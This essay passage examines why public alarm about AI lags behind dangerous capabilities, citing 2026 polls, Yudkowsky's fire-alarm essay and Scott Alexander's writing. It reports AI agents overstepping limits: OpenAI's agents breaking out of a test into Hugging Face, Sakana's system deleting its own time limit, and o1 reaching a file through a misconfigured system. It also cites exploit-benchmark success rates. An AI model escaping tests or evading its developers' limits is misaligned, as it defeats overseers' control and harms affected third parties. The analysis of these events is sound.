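Suppose, as an illustration, that a system's most dangerous skill improves by 20 points a year and its everyday performance by 10, both starting from zero. The system becomes dangerous when the skill reaches 60, and the public becomes alarmed when everyday performance reaches 60. The system is then dangerous after three years, but the public isn't alarmed until three years later, when the dangerous skill has reached 120. If both improved twice as fast, the delay would shrink to a year and a half, but the dangerous skill would still be at 120 when the public became alarmed. There would be no delay if an everyday score of 30 were enough to alarm people.

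### Car washes and cyberattacks

Events in the spring of 2026 fit this pattern. The car-wash question had spread around the world in February. *Chatbot in crisi* (Punto Informatico, 2026) describes users putting it to one chatbot after another and sharing screenshots of the answers. Users also found several chatbots that said Pope Francis's health was improving, almost a year after his death. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026) reports that some Taiwanese users who tried the question complained that GPT was getting worse, and one said it was no wonder so many people were cancelling their subscriptions. Others replied that their ChatGPT had answered correctly.

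In April, Andrej Karpathy was still seeing viral videos of ChatGPT's voice mode fumbling the question. That month AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

The clips and the attack came from different companies' systems, but some models have shown both the weakness and the skill. GPT-5.4 failed the car-wash question in chorrocks' informal check in May, with its thinking mode on or off. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the same model's results on ExploitGym, a test published that month. In each of its 898 tasks, a model has to turn a real software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-5.4 succeeded at 54 of them, GPT-5.5 at 120 and Mythos Preview at 157, or about 17%. Every other combination of model and software succeeded at fewer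 than 15. Someone could therefore have tried most chatbots on the market without using one that was good at this, and ordinary questions would not have revealed the skill anyway.

The jokes continued into the summer. On 9 July, *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content* (Sandlin, 2026) recommended a YouTuber's videos of ChatGPT failing at spelling and counting. Two days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This shows that people can ridicule AI while it is dangerous. It doesn't show that the ridicule made anyone less careful, since a person can laugh at the videos and still want strict rules for the companies.

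### Older versions of the worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of a catastrophe from AI, made a related argument when chatbots were still primitive. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

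Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish, so each stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence, only signs that people can always explain away.

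Experts may not notice the signs either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Such stories are easy to select in hindsight, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it really was 50 years, but he argues that the technology looked equally distant to people in both cases.

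He lists three reasons that leading AI researchers gave for thinking general intelligence was far off. They didn't know how to build it, they found their present work very difficult, and they saw every day how stupid their systems still were. In the last reason, experts are making the inference from simple failures. He replies that a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, so the difficulties an average researcher sees are weak evidence of when it will come. One commenter who expected AI to take longer called this technically true but not probabilistic enough.

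Part of the essay now looks wrong. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would already be a general intelligence by the time it seemed smart in conversation. A later commenter pointed out that ChatGPT seems smart in conversation and asked whether it was therefore a general intelligence. Few people would say that the first version was, so at least one obvious sign came early enough to act on.

*Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is about how people react after such a sign. People used to say that a machine would be intelligent when it could beat a chess champion, hold a conversation or write poetry. As machines did each of these things, people found the method dull and decided the test had been a bad one. Alexander thinks the same is happening with danger. In 2010, he writes, people would have been alarmed by an AI that lied to its users,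 edited its own code to gain power or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 there were examples of all of these, and hardly anyone was frightened.

Two of his examples show why. An "AI scientist" made by the Japanese company Sakana removed a time limit that its developers had set. But its coding tool showed a language model an error and asked for a fix, so when the program ran out of time, deleting the limit was an obvious solution. OpenAI's o1 model, nicknamed Strawberry, was supposed to break into a protected file that the testers had accidentally made unreachable. It got the file through a badly configured part of the computer that it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI called this benign, but also said it contained elements of power seeking.

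Alexander's argument is stronger because he accepts these explanations rather than blaming stubborn sceptics. If every incident has a sensible explanation, people can be right to stay calm each time and still never notice that the incidents are becoming more serious. He suspects that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

### Whether opinion will correct itself

An optimistic reply is that doubts about AI's abilities will disappear once the abilities are obvious. One participant in an online forum about AI risk argued that a typical user hears big claims about ChatGPT, asks it harder and harder questions, catches it in a mistake and decides that it is a toy. People who use it for work, by this account, learn how to ask, get better answers and forgive an occasional error. Opinion therefore splits into two groups, and the split widens as models improve. But the participant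 expected AI eventually to disrupt so many people's lives that nobody sensible would deny what it can do. A participant in another discussion on the forum thought people were more likely to forget they had ever considered AI stupid than to keep believing it.

This prediction about beliefs is plausible, but it doesn't rebut the argument about delay, because it implies that opinion will lag until the effects are widespread. If those effects include a serious attack, opinion will change too late to prevent it. Gallup's polls also suggest that opinion changes slowly, since Americans' low rating of AI at everyday tasks improved only a little between 2023 and 2026.

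The essay on capability denial gives another reason for doubt. Once people accept that computers can write and reason, they may become skeptical of something else instead, such as robots, which are still far from doing a barista's job. Free chatbots have changed opinion much less than its author had expected.

The best reply may be that the public can want caution without believing in AI's abilities. One commenter on that essay wrote that most people already think AI is dangerous, though for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs. The polls support this, so the first two premises of the delay argument need checking against what happened in 2026.

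### What prompted the caution of 2026

The best available comparison shows no rise in public fear before the precautions, though there should have been one if public impressions drove them. *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (Reuters) reports a poll, ending on 5 October, in which 62% of American voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. The share was about the same in August 2025. The attack on Hugging Face, several warnings from inside the industry and the first political response to them all came between the two polls. Steady fear can't by itself explain the timing of that response.

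On the broader question of AI's effect on society, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of adults in September thought the effect was negative, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Both polls also came after the July attack, so they can't show how it affected opinion.

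The events fit the timing better. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Two days later, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. A bill introduced that quickly may have been drafted before the attack, so the attack may have affected its timing more than its content.

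In September a researcher publicly left Anthropic because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight. At the end of the month, President Trump announced that six companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles.

Some precautions don't depend on the public. Morris and colleagues note that the leading developers use their safety frameworks to check for sudden gains in particular dangerous skills, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Here caution responds directly to peaks in AI ability, contrary to the delay argument. It can still fail, as it did when OpenAI missed signs that its agents were escaping from their tests.

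The second premise also looks weak. In October 2025, nine months before the attack, nearly nine in ten American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Few of them can have learned this from using chatbots. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH in October 2026, found that 57% thought AI bad for society but only 49% thought it bad for them personally. So at least some people judge AI's effect on society by something other than their own experience of it.

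By the autumn, American opinion favored tighter limits on AI than the law imposed. In the September poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In the Reuters poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. But by early October Congress had not agreed on any legislation, and the companies' voluntary principles set no penalty for breaking them.

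Trump's reason for not restricting AI was competition with China, not doubt about what AI can do. Many Americans share his concern about China. CBS News found in September that they wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

People distrusted the government before the summer too. In May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans doubted government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. In the October Reuters poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all. The questions differ, so the figures can't show a trend.

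In the United States in 2026, public disbelief in AI's abilities doesn't appear to have been the main obstacle to caution. The delay argument may still hold for other countries or for future dangers. Public concern may also have mattered indirectly, since AI had become an issue in the November congressional elections and politicians had a reason to respond.

### Alarm, publicity and blame

Reactions to the Hugging Face attack only partly bear out Alexander's prediction that nothing AI does will seem scary once it has happened. The attack, in which agents hacked their way out of a test, almost exactly matched one of his examples. The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar calling it "extremely alarming" and asking for compulsory safety tests. Willison called it science fiction that had happened.

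Others did find it dull. Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* described the attack as software doing what it was meant to do, automating the discovery of weaknesses in networks. It quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who saw the announcement as part of a publicity campaign that began in 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full. In his view, a company that calls its technology dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful.

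Thickstun acknowledged that language models were getting quite good at finding security flaws, and said that defenders could use the models too. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first said that an AI had carried out the attack. It did so on 16 July, before it knew whose system was responsible.

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" for the opposite reason. She thought it played down the seriousness of what OpenAI had done, and she had expected that someone might go to prison. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, likewise said that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the machine. People who call an incident publicity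 may therefore want more caution, and a poll that counted them as dismissing the danger would be wrong.

The attack also resembled Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room. According to Hindustan Times, hardly anyone paid attention to Hugging Face's notice on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI's statement about the same attack made headlines around the world. It drew more attention partly because it revealed that the agents were OpenAI's own. But the attention may also have made it easier for people to say they were worried, as an alarm does.

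### What might narrow the gap

Campaigners and researchers have suggested several ways to bring people's impressions of AI systems closer to what the systems can do. Where these have been tested, the experiments measured people's trust in a system or their expectations of its ability, but none measured how much caution people wanted afterwards.

| Suggestion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Let people use strong AI agents | Anecdotes, and surveys of users that conflict |
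| Demonstrate what AI can do | Experiments on expected ability |
| Publish each model's strengths and weaknesses | Proposal only |
| Present AI as less humanlike | Experiment on which jobs people gave a system |
| Agree in advance on what should cause alarm | Proposal only |

Hands-on use is the remedy with the most enthusiastic supporters. One participant in the discussion of capability denial said that nothing changed sceptical friends' minds except, sometimes, giving them an agent such as Claude Code. The participant also worried about this, because people who come to believe in powerful AI often want to build it. Use can also lower people's opinion of AI, as it did among the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. That trial involved manual work and chatbots from 2025, so an agent that writes a working program in front of its user might have a different effect.

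There is better evidence that demonstrations help. In the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, a success on a very hard problem raised people's expectations of ChatGPT more than a success on an easy one. But Vafa and colleagues found that people seldom extend their opinion of a model on one task to an unrelated task, so a mathematical proof may do little to persuade anyone that a model can break into a network. A PauseAI volunteer reported the same difficulty with mathematics and programming scores, because people expect computers to be good at such things. The volunteer suggested telling people about AI's abilities in biology instead, but had no data on whether this works.

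When a developer demonstrates that its model has a dangerous skill, the demonstration can look like an advertisement. A government body such as AISI gains less from making a model look powerful, so the public may find its results easier to believe. Nobody has yet compared how much the public believes each source.

Morris and colleagues propose publishing profiles of each model's strengths and weaknesses. A profile might show that a model is very persuasive but often wrong about facts. They also suggest short tutorials that explain these strengths and weaknesses to new users, and separate lessons for schoolchildren, workers and policymakers. A model could also warn users when it is likely to handle a request badly, or send them to a model that would handle it better. For governments, the most useful part may be a record of which skills are improving fastest, so that banks and power companies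 have time to prepare.

The proposal is theoretical, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles might confuse people. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives it slight, indirect support. When people could see the tool's whole record, failures on easy tasks did not clearly put them off more than failures on hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested a less humanlike presentation, a "black box", and fewer participants trusted it with every problem. But participants also expected less of it from the start. A less humanlike presentation could therefore reduce excessive trust but also encourage people to underestimate what the system can do, which is the error the delay argument is about.

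The last suggestion, from a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay, is to ask AI researchers what would alarm them, or what they are confident AI could not do within a few years, and to return to them when it happens. Yudkowsky had tried something similar with a panel of experts, asking for the least impressive feat they were sure AI would not manage in two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that no system would reach 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a system had risen from 50 to 60% to about 70%.

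Writing the answers down would make it harder to decide afterwards that the test had been a bad one, but it would not make anyone act on the result. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood. An agreed warning sign for AI would need the same preparation, and people would have to decide in advance who will do what when it appears.
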